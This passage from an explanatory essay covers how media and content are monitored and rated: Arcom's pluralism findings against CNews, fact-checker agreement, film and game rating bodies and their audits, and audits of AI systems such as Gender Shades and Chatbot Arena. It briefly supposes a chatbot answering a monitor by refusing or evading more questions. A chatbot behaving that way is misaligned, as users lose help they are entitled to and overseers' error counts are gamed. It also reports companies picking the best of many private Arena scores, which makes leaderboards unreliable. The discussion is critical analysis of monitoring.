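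Opponents preferred to discuss RSF itself. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, the rapporteur, Charles Alloncle, asked RSF's president about his Maoist youth and about grants from George Soros's foundations (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2026). Those may be fair questions to put to a watchdog, but the answers can't establish who was on air at three in the morning.

### The formal notice of June 2026

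RSF complained again in January 2026, this time about CNews's commentators and guests as well as its politicians. Arcom examined 168 hours of the channel's most-watched programmes from March 2025, which made up more than half of the channel's audience that month. Its staff divided each programme into topics, using a standard news-industry classification, and noted what the speakers said and whether anyone contradicted them. Five themes dominated: security, the war in Ukraine, the left-wing party La France insoumise, relations with Algeria, and political life in general.

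According to Arcom's *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026), panellists in more than three-quarters of the segments on these themes either shared one view with minor variations or left a dissenter isolated. Arcom also blamed the format, in which presenters often set the editorial line at the start and guests who disagreed got less time. It ordered the channel to comply in future, a step that allows penalties for further breaches.

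CNews had argued that its guests and topics were diverse enough, and gave examples of disagreement on air. Arcom thought the examples were not enough to change the result, according to Blocman (2026), in *Pluralism in the expression of different schools of thought*. The channel's supporters make a broader argument, the best on its side, that left-leaning outlets have long dominated French media, so a conservative channel adds variety even if its own panels agree with one another (Brussels Signal, *Conservative news channel CNews targeted by Arcom again*, 2026). The Conseil d'État had already rejected this argument as a matter of law, since its 2024 ruling requires variety within each outlet as well as between them. But that is a decision about what kind of media a country should have, and the United States made a different one in 1987, when its regulator dropped the fairness doctrine, which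 had required broadcasters to air contrasting views.

Szczepanski (2026), in *Pluralism of Opinions*, objects that Arcom has moved from measuring airtime to evaluating ideas. Arcom replies that channels are free to choose their topics and have an editorial line, and that single programmes need not be balanced. Both descriptions seem accurate. Arcom no longer has to decide whether a commentator is on the right, but it must decide whether two commentators agree. Suppose both want longer prison sentences, but one would build new prisons and the other would deport foreign prisoners. A viewer on the left will hear one opinion, while a viewer on the right may hear a real argument. Arcom gives "more than three-quarters" for each main theme instead of an exact figure, so readers can't tell how much the finding depends on such cases. It does name dozens of broadcasts by date, so critics can watch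 them and judge for themselves.

I have little confidence in this guess, but the imbalance seems large enough that a moderately different rule would not have reversed the finding.

CNews said it would challenge the notice in court. In July Arcom issued a second one, over a report and a debate that it judged too favourable to Rachida Dati, a candidate in the municipal elections. The next day Arcom's chairman, Martin Ajdari, said he had no wish to close the channel (RTL, *Aucune intention de fermer CNews*, 2026). *Pétition contre CNews* (Merle, 2026) reports that by mid-November the dispute was still before the Conseil d'État and members of parliament had shelved a petition against the channel that had gathered more than a million signatures. On 26 November RSF asked Arcom to take CNews off the air for a month, citing 61 hours of programmes from September, and the channel accused RSF of hounding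 it (Satellifacts, *RSF : saisine de l’Arcom pour suspendre CNews pendant un mois*, 2026).

### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Fact-checkers also disagree, even though they judge single statements. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim, a political scientist then at Stanford, compared two of the best-known American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. On those, their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would match on 30 percent of statements by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they matched on about 66 percent. Social scientists usually want a considerably higher kappa before they rely on a set of ratings.

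PolitiFact and the Post mostly agreed on plain truths and outright falsehoods, and disagreed mainly about statements in between, such as those that were half true or mostly false. Some of the disagreement may come from the fact that Lim had to match PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with the Post's system of up to four Pinocchios.

A later study suggests that much of this disagreement is not contradiction. Sian Lee and colleagues, in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (2023), found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had rated. After they adjusted for small differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute Lim. Snopes checks many viral rumours, such as faked photographs, which are usually either true or false, whereas politicians tend to say things that are accurate in one sense and misleading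 in another. The adjustment also removes the fine distinctions that the Pinocchios are meant to show and on which Lim's fact-checkers disagreed.

The low overlap is easier to defend. Two newsrooms with small staffs have no reason to check the same statements, and readers are probably better off if they don't. But the low overlap also makes counts of false ratings a poor way to compare politicians, because the totals depend on which statements the fact-checkers picked.

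Scholars had already debated whether agreement among fact-checkers would prove much. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler complained that fact-checkers treat ambiguous political claims as if they had a definite truth value. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that the main American fact-checkers usually reached consistent conclusions. Uscinski answered that people with similar training and outlooks can agree and all be wrong. He is right, and his point applies to every reliability score in this field. But persistent disagreement is a bad sign, because two contradictory ratings of one statement can't both be right.

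### What a recount can settle

Opening the records helped most when the dispute was about what had been said, or when. Harrison could test the Glasgow group's quotations only because ITN let him see the scripts, and the argument about politicians' night-time appearances on CNews also needs to be checked against the records. In later work, Gerbner's team claimed, partly on the basis of the General Social Survey, that people who watch a lot of television see the world as more dangerous. Anyone can use the data from this large American survey, so the sociologist Paul Hirsch didn't need the team's permission to reanalyse it in 1980. He found that most of the relationship vanished once he controlled for several characteristics of the viewers at once. Gerbner's team disputed this, but they also changed their theory to put more weight on a subtler claim, that heavy viewing draws different groups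 towards a common outlook.

Narrowing the definition to require an intention to harm ended most of the argument about accidents, but it also meant abandoning Gerbner's question about who gets hurt in fiction. Where coders can code the context reliably, it is usually better to code it separately, because the disputed cases stay in the data and readers can decide whether to count them.

Neither method could establish whether a channel with one outlook is a defect or adds variety, or how much of the news about a strike should concern its causes. People can agree on every number and still disagree about these questions. A monitor can state which answer it has assumed and report what the figures would be under another. It would be hard to ask much more of anyone who grades a chatbot's answers for balance.

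## How do ratings bodies classify, and how accurate are their labels?

A cinema can apply only one age limit to a film, so a ratings body has to settle on a single label, while a researcher can publish separate totals for two definitions of violence. Some ratings bodies pay their own staff to watch everything. Others let the company that made the film or game fill in a form, and then check some of the results.

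### Parents who vote on films

In the United States, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rates films for the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association. The association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require a new rater to have a child between five and fifteen and no other tie to the entertainment industry. Raters serve for up to seven years, and CARA keeps most of their names secret to protect them from pressure. Their job is to choose the rating that most American parents would think right, not to judge whether a film is good or harmful.

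The raters watch the finished film, and each gives a senior rater a preliminary ballot before the discussion starts, so one persuasive colleague can't shape everyone's first opinion. They then agree on a rating and fill in final ballots that list the content that led to it. CARA's chair told NBC Los Angeles that at least five people must have seen the film and that a simple majority decides the rating.

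Most of the standards depend on words such as "intense" and "persistent", which the raters have to interpret. One of the few mechanical standards covers swearing. A single use of a harsh sexual swear word as an expletive means at least a PG-13, and a second means an R, which keeps out children under 17 unless an adult comes with them. But the raters can keep the film at PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would agree.

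A producer who dislikes the rating can cut the film and submit it again, or appeal. The appeals board, most of whose members come from studios and cinema companies, watches the film, hears fifteen minutes of argument from each side and votes by secret ballot. The board needs a two-thirds vote to overturn a rating, and members may vote to overturn only if they find the rating "clearly erroneous". CARA (2024) reports that it rates 500 to 600 films a year, with usually fewer than five appeals.

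The small number of appeals is weak evidence that CARA's ratings are accurate, because a producer who expects to lose has good reason to trim a scene instead. Only producers and distributors can appeal, and only for a less restrictive rating. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film deserved an R cannot appeal, so appeals can correct only ratings that are too strict.

### Asking the public

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) also has staff who watch films, but it works from published guidelines that it revises every four or five years after consulting the public. It spoke to 12,000 people for the guidelines that took effect on 1 May 2024, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports that these people had become more worried about violence at every age rating. ITV News' *Film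 censors to get tougher on violence and sex* (2024) gave two early James Bond films, *Goldfinger* and *From Russia With Love*, as examples of films that could move from PG to 12A.

Those films are sixty years old and haven't changed, but their ratings partly reflect what the British public thought when the BBFC last asked. Counts of 12A films from before and after May 2024 therefore rest on different standards. The consultation gives the BBFC a good answer to general complaints that it is too strict or too lax. It helps less with a particular film, because two people can agree that strong violence belongs at 15 and still disagree about whether a given fight scene counts as strong.

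### Companies that rate their own programmes

The BBFC classified 1,315 cinema films in 2025, the most in its history, and streaming services and broadcasters add far more material than a small staff could watch. About 25 years ago, the Dutch broadcasting and film industries set up an institute, NICAM, to run a cheaper system called Kijkwijzer. NICAM trains coders who work inside the companies.

According to NICAM (2014), a coder takes a course, passes an exam and receives a login. For each production, the coder answers a fixed online questionnaire, and a program turns the answers into an age and a set of symbols. Kijkwijzer explains that the questions cover violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, and coarse language. Each subject produces its own age, and the highest becomes the rating. A film that scores 12 for violence and 9 for fear therefore gets a 12 with the symbol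 for violence but not the one for fear.

The coder only reports what is on the screen. The people who wrote the questionnaire and the program have already decided what makes a film suitable for a twelve-year-old. This should make coders more consistent, but a coder's employer may still prefer a lower age rating. NICAM therefore tests its coders every year, makes those who do badly retake the exam, and checks a random sample of classifications. It reports the results to the Dutch media authority. According to NICAM, viewers can also complain, and an independent committee can correct a rating and impose a penalty.

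*Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020) found that random checks showed a high share of correct classifications, although the media authority had pointed to fluctuations and a decline for cinema and television. Over five years the number of classifications had grown by 53 percent, while the average cost per classification fell from €139 in 2015 to €91 in 2018. "Correct" here means that a coder gave the same answer as NICAM's own experts. The checks are therefore good evidence that coders apply the questionnaire properly, but they do not test whether the questionnaire gives the right films a 12 rating.

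Netflix does something similar in Britain. Its staff watched the whole catalogue and tagged sex scenes, violence and foul language, and an algorithm then turned the tags into BBFC ratings, according to *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content* (Roseveare, 2020). Only the last step is automatic, although people call this automated classification. The BBFC (2019) became the auditor, and it now checks a proportion of the ratings each month under an agreement that runs until at least late 2028. For HBO Max, the BBFC has so far decided the ratings itself. An AI tool flagged violence, nudity and bad language, and BBFC staff rated the entire catalogue in six months.

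Five years into its partnership with Netflix, the BBFC reported that 96 percent of parents who had noticed the ratings on the platform found them helpful, but it gave no error rate. The British government could not supply one either. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government had not assessed these partnerships (Twycross (2025), in *Streaming*).

Australia has published accuracy figures for a tool that Netflix built to apply Australian ratings. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes a trial in two stages. Officials first audited 119 titles, most of them chosen to expose faults, and Netflix adjusted the tool during the audit. They then drew 127 titles at random from 473 new decisions. Trained assessors watched each one and recommended a rating, and the government's Classification Board made the final decision.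 Testing on new titles was important because Netflix had already corrected the tool using the earlier ones.

The tool and the Board agreed on 117 of the 127 titles, or 92 percent. The tool rated five titles one step too high and five one step too low. The report's headline figure is 96 percent because it also accepts the five high ratings, since an overcautious label still protects children. That is defensible for an age rating, though filmmakers whose work is rated too high might object.

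An overall percentage can also hide where the errors fall. Four of the five lenient ratings were for titles that the Board rated MA 15+, the level at which children under 15 need an adult with them. The tool rated these titles M, which is only advice. It was too lenient on about one in nine of the Board's MA 15+ titles, where mistakes mattered most, though with so few cases the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

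### Games and what their makers disclose

Nobody can watch a whole video game, because what appears depends on what the player does. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates games in North America, asks publishers of boxed games to complete a questionnaire and submit a video that includes the most extreme material. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating and descriptors such as "Blood" or "Strong Language". The ESRB plays some games after release and can punish publishers who left something out, but before release it depends heavily on what publishers choose to send.

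Downloaded games are rated without a video, through an online questionnaire that gives a developer a separate rating for each region at once. The questionnaire is run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the ESRB and its counterparts in Europe, Germany, Australia and Brazil created. Australia tested it for a year from July 2015. It produced 496,311 classifications in that time, whereas the Classification Board had classified 514 games in 2014–15, according to the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016).

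One official downloaded and played 432 randomly chosen games. The sample had about equal numbers from each rating category, so that the rarer categories had enough games to study. The department then weighted the results to match the real mix of categories. The questionnaire's category matched the Board's about 81 percent of the time.

Officials found only three cases in which undeclared material would have raised the rating, though they had worried that developers would hide content. Developers much more often declared too much. The maker of *Whack a Mole* reported blood and gore that the official couldn't find, and the developer of *Train War Sniper 3D* reported so much blood that the game was rated R 18+, for adults only, until the Board reduced it to M. The department suspected that excessive caution and unclear questions were partly to blame, but few developers replied when it asked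 them.

Advertisements inside games caused a different problem, because they can change each time someone plays and developers often don't know which ones will appear. When the Board raised the rating of a G-rated game, the reason was usually an advertisement, such as one for a gambling game. Officials couldn't audit one game, *Survival Island: Australia Story*, because Google removed it before they could get a copy. Reports that the game involved killing Indigenous Australians had caused an outcry.

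The department received only five complaints from the public and took this as a sign that people were satisfied. But a survey in the same evaluation found that 19 percent of respondents had heard of the tool, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that people were satisfied.

### Do the labels match the content?

Ratings bodies often cite surveys of parents. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports that 91 percent of parents believe the ratings help them make better choices. Such surveys are weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because parents seldom check a rating against the film, and many use ratings so they don't have to watch it first. To test the labels, someone outside the system has to review the content again.

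*A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (2001), by David Walsh and Douglas Gentile, compared the industries' own labels with parents' judgments. A panel of parents assessed films, programmes and games on ten aspects, including suitability for children of different ages. The parents agreed with the industries about which products were unsuitable for children, but often disagreed about those labelled suitable, especially products for teenagers. Violence was the main reason for the disagreement.

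Walsh and Gentile worked for the National Institute on Media and the Family, which campaigned for better ratings and may have attracted stricter parents than average. That matters because CARA aims for the majority view. But a strict panel that simply disliked the system would probably have objected to the adult ratings too, and these parents accepted those ratings. This suggests that the labels are most reliable for films rated for adults, about which parents need the least advice.

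*Violence, Sex and Profanity in Films* (2004), by Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, found that films with the same rating came to contain more violence, sex and swearing between 1992 and 2003. The study covered about 1,900 films and used scores from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two websites that describe films' content for parents. Films with the same rating also differed widely from one another, and animated G-rated films scored higher for violence than other G-rated films.

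This change, usually called "ratings creep", may be consistent with CARA's rules, which tell raters to reflect parents' current values. If parents became more tolerant, the ratings should have moved. Even so, a parent who remembers what PG-13 meant ten years earlier would be misled. The measurement is also in doubt, because the websites' own reviewers may have changed their habits over eleven years. Having new reviewers score old and recent films in random order would largely resolve that doubt.

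In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004), Kevin Haninger and Thompson looked for content missing from game labels. They randomly sampled 81 of the 396 games released by April 2001 that the ESRB had rated T, for teenagers, and played each for at least an hour. In 39 of them (48 percent), they saw content that could have warranted a descriptor the game didn't carry. In seven, they didn't see content that the label mentioned.

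These two results deserve different weight. An hour is a small part of most games, so the seven labels may refer to later scenes, and the researchers probably missed some unlabelled content too. The 48 percent may therefore understate how often content goes unlabelled. Unlabelled content doesn't necessarily make a label wrong, though, since the ESRB doesn't intend descriptors as a complete list. Similarly, under CARA's rules, a film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain violence, as long as the violence alone would have earned no more than a PG-13. Under either system, parents who assume that no violence warning means no violence can be wrong even when the raters made no mistakes.

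### Rating news sites

NewsGuard's journalists rate news websites on nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| NewsGuard's criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
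| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Identifies its writers | 5 |

Before NewsGuard fails a site on any criterion, an analyst asks the site for comment, and the published explanation includes the reply. This is fairer than keeping ballots secret, as CARA does, and it lets the publisher catch factual mistakes. The published explanation also lets readers disagree with the weights. A site that failed only the two most heavily weighted criteria, by repeatedly publishing falsehoods and gathering news irresponsibly, would still score 60, which NewsGuard labels "credible with exceptions". In practice such a site would probably fail on corrections or headlines too, but someone who cares mainly about truth should read the individual criteria and not just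 the total.

Researchers compare raters with each other because there is no official list of good newspapers to test these scores against. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High Level of Correspondence across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (2023) and found that the sets generally correlated highly. They then estimated the missing scores and combined the sets into one scale covering 11,520 sites.

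A high correlation means that experts rank sites in much the same order, but they can still disagree about which sites are acceptable. Suppose one rater gives three sites 90, 70 and 50, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20. The correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 60 the first rater passes two sites and the second passes only one. Experts also agree on the order more easily when the list ranges from national newspapers to sites that invent stories. Each score applies to a whole site, so a newspaper with 95 points can still publish a false article.

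### Could chatbot companies rate their own products?

A system like IARC's could work well for facts that a company knows about its own chatbot, such as whether it remembers past conversations, carries advertising or allows sexual role play, and what the company has instructed it to do when a user mentions suicide. With a common questionnaire, every company would answer identically worded questions. An outside body could then test a random sample of the answers and publish the errors, as Australia did with Netflix. Even a careless answer would be a public statement that others could hold the company to.

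The answers themselves are much harder to label in advance. A film certificate works because the film is finished. CARA may keep a copy of what it rated, and every copy in circulation must be identical to it. If a re-edited version of a film already in cinemas gets a different rating, the distributor normally has to withdraw the original for 90 days before releasing the new version. A chatbot composes each answer after the label is in place, and the company may change the model next week. The advertisements that frustrated the Australian auditors posed a similar problem, but with a chatbot it affects the whole product.

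Ratings bodies have met this problem in online games, where strangers can say anything to each other, and have mostly not tried to solve it. The ESRB tells buyers that it doesn't rate online interactions, and the Australian label adds "online interactivity". These notices are honest, and they are reasonable when chat is a small part of a game. On a chatbot, the same notice would mean that nearly everything a parent wants to know about is unrated.

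A more useful label would give a measured rate and the date it was measured, though this requires a lot of testing. If an auditor posing as a thirteen-year-old holds 300 conversations with a chatbot and never receives sexual content, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's conversations resemble those of real teenagers, which is much less certain than any assumption in the Netflix audit.

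Chatbot companies are unlikely to be as cautious as the game developers. A developer knows whether a game contains blood and may lose little by declaring it. No company can know how often its chatbot will give wrong medical advice next month, and it would lose a great deal by announcing a high figure, so outsiders would have to measure the rate themselves.

Monitors could also borrow from NewsGuard and rate the company's habits, such as whether it announces changes to the model or corrects errors that people report. Companies could reply before publication, and most of these habits change less often than the chatbot's answers do. But a company could earn full marks for its habits while its chatbot tells a voter the wrong election date, so these ratings should stay separate from the measured rates. The measured rates should also expire when the company replaces the model, if not sooner.

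## Do monitoring and ratings change what producers make?

A producer's improvement after a critical report is weak evidence that monitoring works, though monitors often take credit for it. The producer may have been about to improve anyway, or the report may have covered an unusually bad month. The most reliable test is to choose at random who is monitored. Researchers have done this with fact-checking of politicians.

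### Fact-checkers and politicians

*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) describes an experiment, run before the November 2012 election, on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local partner. Nyhan and Reifler couldn't control whom PolitiFact checked, so they varied how much reason legislators had to worry about it. They sent one group three letters warning that a bad rating could damage a politician's reputation and chances of re-election, with examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. A second group got letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, in case people behave better when they know they are being studied. The remaining legislators got no letters.

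PolitiFact rated a statement "half true" or worse for 1.0 percent of the legislators who had received the warning and 1.8 percent of the others. A research assistant who didn't know which legislators had received which letter also searched for news articles that questioned a legislator's accuracy. When the two measures are combined, 1.3 percent of the warned legislators faced criticism, compared with 2.8 percent of the rest. The letters that mentioned only a study made no significant difference.

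The warning letters seem to have cut criticism by about half, but only 27 legislators were criticised, five of them in the warned group. If the letters had no effect, a fall this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which counts only a fall as evidence. The more common two-sided test would roughly double that probability, putting it just above the usual 5 percent limit for significance. For PolitiFact's ratings alone, the difference wasn't significant even on the one-sided test.

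The experiment also measured criticism, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Legislators who received the warning got about as much press coverage as the others, so they don't seem to have spoken less, but they may have made vaguer claims. Fact-checkers don't normally mail warnings to politicians. The experiment tested a reminder in states where PolitiFact already operated, so it can't show what happens when a fact-checker first opens.

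*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023) later tried to repeat the finding, using a similar warning around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and examining the accuracy of state legislators' Twitter posts. It found only "limited evidence" of an effect, even in places where local media had recently teamed up with fact-checkers. Politicians may fear a bad rating less during a fiercely partisan fight, so this doesn't refute the 2012 experiment, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that experiment.

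An Italian experiment came closer to testing fact-checking itself. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2022), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected every statement of theirs that the main news agencies reported. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one MP from those who had said something incorrect the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking company, then published a check of one of that MP's false statements and tagged the MP on Twitter. It checked nobody else in the sample during the experiment.

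Before their fact checks, the ten chosen MPs made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. Afterwards the figure fell by 0.38 relative to the other MPs, and the effect lasted at least eight weeks. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people picked after a bad week tend to have a better one next. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the chosen MPs with others who had been eligible in the same week, the fall was 0.27, which is still large but comes from only ten people.

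The MPs also made verifiable claims less often after a fact check. The share of weeks in which they made at least one fell by about 15 percentage points from 63 percent, although the evidence for this drop is weaker. An MP who stops quoting false unemployment figures may have started quoting correct ones, or may now just say that the economy is in ruins. Mattozzi and colleagues found some of both, since the share of verifiable claims that were false fell too. A chatbot company could likewise respond to a monitor by making its product decline more questions, so anyone who counts a chatbot's errors should also count its refusals and evasions.

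### Selling restricted films and games

From 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, tested whether shops and cinemas followed the entertainment industry's age ratings. It recruited 13- to 16-year-olds, sent them in without a parent, and recorded whether they could buy the product. For the 2003 survey the teenagers visited 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states, according to the FTC. The percentages below are the share of attempts in which they were able to buy.

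| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games rated M (17 and over) | 85 | 78 | 69 | 13 | 13 |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 46 | 48 | 36 | 33 | 24 |
| R-rated films on DVD | – | – | 81 | 38 | 30 |
| Music with a parental advisory label | 85 | 90 | 83 | 64 | 47 |

The fall for games is very large, and the FTC's practice of publishing results for named chains may have contributed. But the surveys had no comparison group of shops that the FTC left alone, and repeated testing didn't always bring improvement. The FTC (2008) reported that cinemas sold tickets to 36 percent of the teenagers in 2003 and 35 percent five years later.

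Games retailers had another reason to improve. In 2005 California passed a law against selling violent games to minors, and the industry fought it to the Supreme Court. When the next survey results came out, the retailers' trade association, EMA (2011), cited them as proof that there was "no need for punitive government regulation". The court struck the law down in June 2011. The rate for games was still 13 percent the following spring, so retailers didn't relax as soon as the law was gone. By then the ESRB, the games ratings board, was sending its own undercover shoppers to member stores twice a year.

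The results for individual chains suggest that the improvement was narrow. According to the FTC, Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts in 2012, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the teenagers who tried to buy them, although both ratings have the same age limit. Target had evidently learned to enforce the limit more strictly for games, which the industry audited most closely. In its previous survey, the FTC had also found that music shops were far worse than other retailers at turning teenagers away. The parental advisory label doesn't specify an age, so cashiers had no clear rule to follow.

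None of this shows that studios made their games less violent. A studio can keep making the same game while shops become stricter about who buys it. The ratings were meant to limit who could buy a game, and that may have satisfied parents, but campaigners against media violence usually wanted a bigger change.

### Journalists who count their own guests

The BBC's 50:50 project changed what a producer made, and it began without any outside monitor. In January 2017 Ros Atkins, who presented the news programme *Outside Source*, and his team started counting the men and women who appeared on each edition. They counted only people they could choose, such as reporters, experts and guests, and left out people the story couldn't do without, such as a prime minister who had just resigned. Within four months the share of women rose from 39 to 50 percent.

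Other BBC teams joined voluntarily and shared their figures with each other every month. The BBC reported that in April 2019, 74 percent of the English-language programmes that had taken part for at least a year had reached 50 percent women. Over roughly the same period, the Global Media Monitoring Project found that the share of women in the news worldwide hardly changed.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Global Media Monitoring Project also counts people whom producers can't choose, such as the prime minister. The teams that joined 50:50 were also volunteers who wanted the number to rise, and they did their own counting. Still, 50:50 shows how quickly producers can change something when they control it and see the result the same day. An editor who sees that last night's programme had three women among twelve guests knows they are responsible and can book different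 guests for tomorrow, whereas an editor who reads that women make up 26 percent of people in the world's news can reasonably assume that the fault lies elsewhere.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-documented case of an outside audit changing AI products concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, on the faces of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers privately gave the companies several weeks' notice, then named them when they published the results in early 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

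Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. The high error rates of the other two, Amazon and Kairos, are weak evidence of what happens without publicity, because nobody knows how they would have scored in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random, picking Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had already joined the public discussion of the audit. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades*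 when they announced their improvements, which is more persuasive evidence that the audit had an effect.

IBM reran the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave a confidence score of at least 99 percent, while they had counted every answer. IBM's figure could be accurate for those answers, but a customer who used all of the software's answers would have seen a much higher error rate.

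The improvement also applied to only one task. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, mostly from other companies, on a different task: deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When an audit leads a company to fix the function it tested, that gives little assurance about related functions.

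### Did later audits have the same effect?

Some producers have changed their products after outside scrutiny. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of Twitter's automatic photo cropping. In 2020 users noticed that the previews often showed a white face and cut out a Black one, and they posted experiments to demonstrate it. Twitter ran its own tests, found a smaller bias than many of the posts implied, and in 2021 stopped cropping most photographs automatically. The paper also cites an algorithm that a Dutch agency used to choose which students to investigate for grant fraud. After outside audits found that it had disproportionately selected students with a migration background, the government apologised and promised compensation.

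In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recounts, ProPublica argued that the program was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white ones. The developer replied that the program was fair by another standard, because a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

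Both could be right. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60 percent of those it labels "high risk" reoffend, as do 20 percent of those it labels "low risk". In the first group it labels 50 people high risk, including 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend. In the second it labels 20 people high risk, including 8 of the 72 who don't reoffend. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet the program wrongly flags 33 percent of non-reoffenders in the first and 11 percent in the second. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can fully satisfy both standards, so publicity could make the developer choose between them but not meet both.

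It is hard to say how often audits succeed because the well-known ones are a poor sample. Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed the field in *AI auditing* (2024) and found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. But *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that internal audits may lead companies to correct faults before the public hears of them.

### Improving the score

For decades the American audience research company Nielsen measured most local television audiences in four "sweeps" months, usually November, February, May and July. Households recorded their viewing in paper diaries, and stations used the results to set advertising prices for the following months. Networks therefore saved miniseries, celebrity guests and season finales for the sweeps, and local newsrooms ran their most alarming investigations then.

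Even accurate diaries could mislead an advertiser who bought time in March based on February's audience. The simplest remedy was to measure all year. As Nielsen replaced diaries with electronic meters in local markets, stations had less to gain from a single month of high ratings.

Film studios re-edit films to get less restrictive ratings. In 1999 Warner Bros. inserted computer-generated figures to hide parts of an orgy scene in the American release of Stanley Kubrick's *Eyes Wide Shut*. The film got an R instead of an NC-17, the rating that bars children altogether. The edit was arguably legitimate, since raters classify what is on the screen. But the scene was still an orgy, so the change did very little for parents worried about the film's themes.

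Studios can also put the removed material back. Many films rated R in cinemas came out on DVD in an "unrated" version, often with scenes the cinema audience hadn't seen. In the FTC's 2012 survey, teenagers sent to buy these discs succeeded 30 percent of the time.

The raters of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* never saw its interactive sex scene. The developer, Rockstar, had disabled the scene before release but left the code on the disc. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer, Patrick Wildenborg, published a small modification, known as "Hot Coffee", that unlocked it. Rockstar first blamed hackers, but owners of the console versions soon showed that the scene was on their discs too.

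In July the ESRB changed the rating from M to Adults Only, and the big chains took the game off their shelves. The ESRB then required publishers to disclose locked content as well as what players would normally see. Rockstar may not have meant to deceive anyone, because developers often disable unfinished material when removing it might break something else. Either way, the raters had relied on what the publisher chose to show them, and the fault was discovered because an outsider could examine the finished product.

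### A public ranking of chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question and compare answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer and then learns which models wrote them. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry method to turn the votes into a score for each model, taking into account how strong its opponents were. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the first should win about 1/(1 + 10^((b−a)/400)) of the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent.

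Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

When a company tests several versions of a model and keeps only the highest score, the published score rises even if the versions are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

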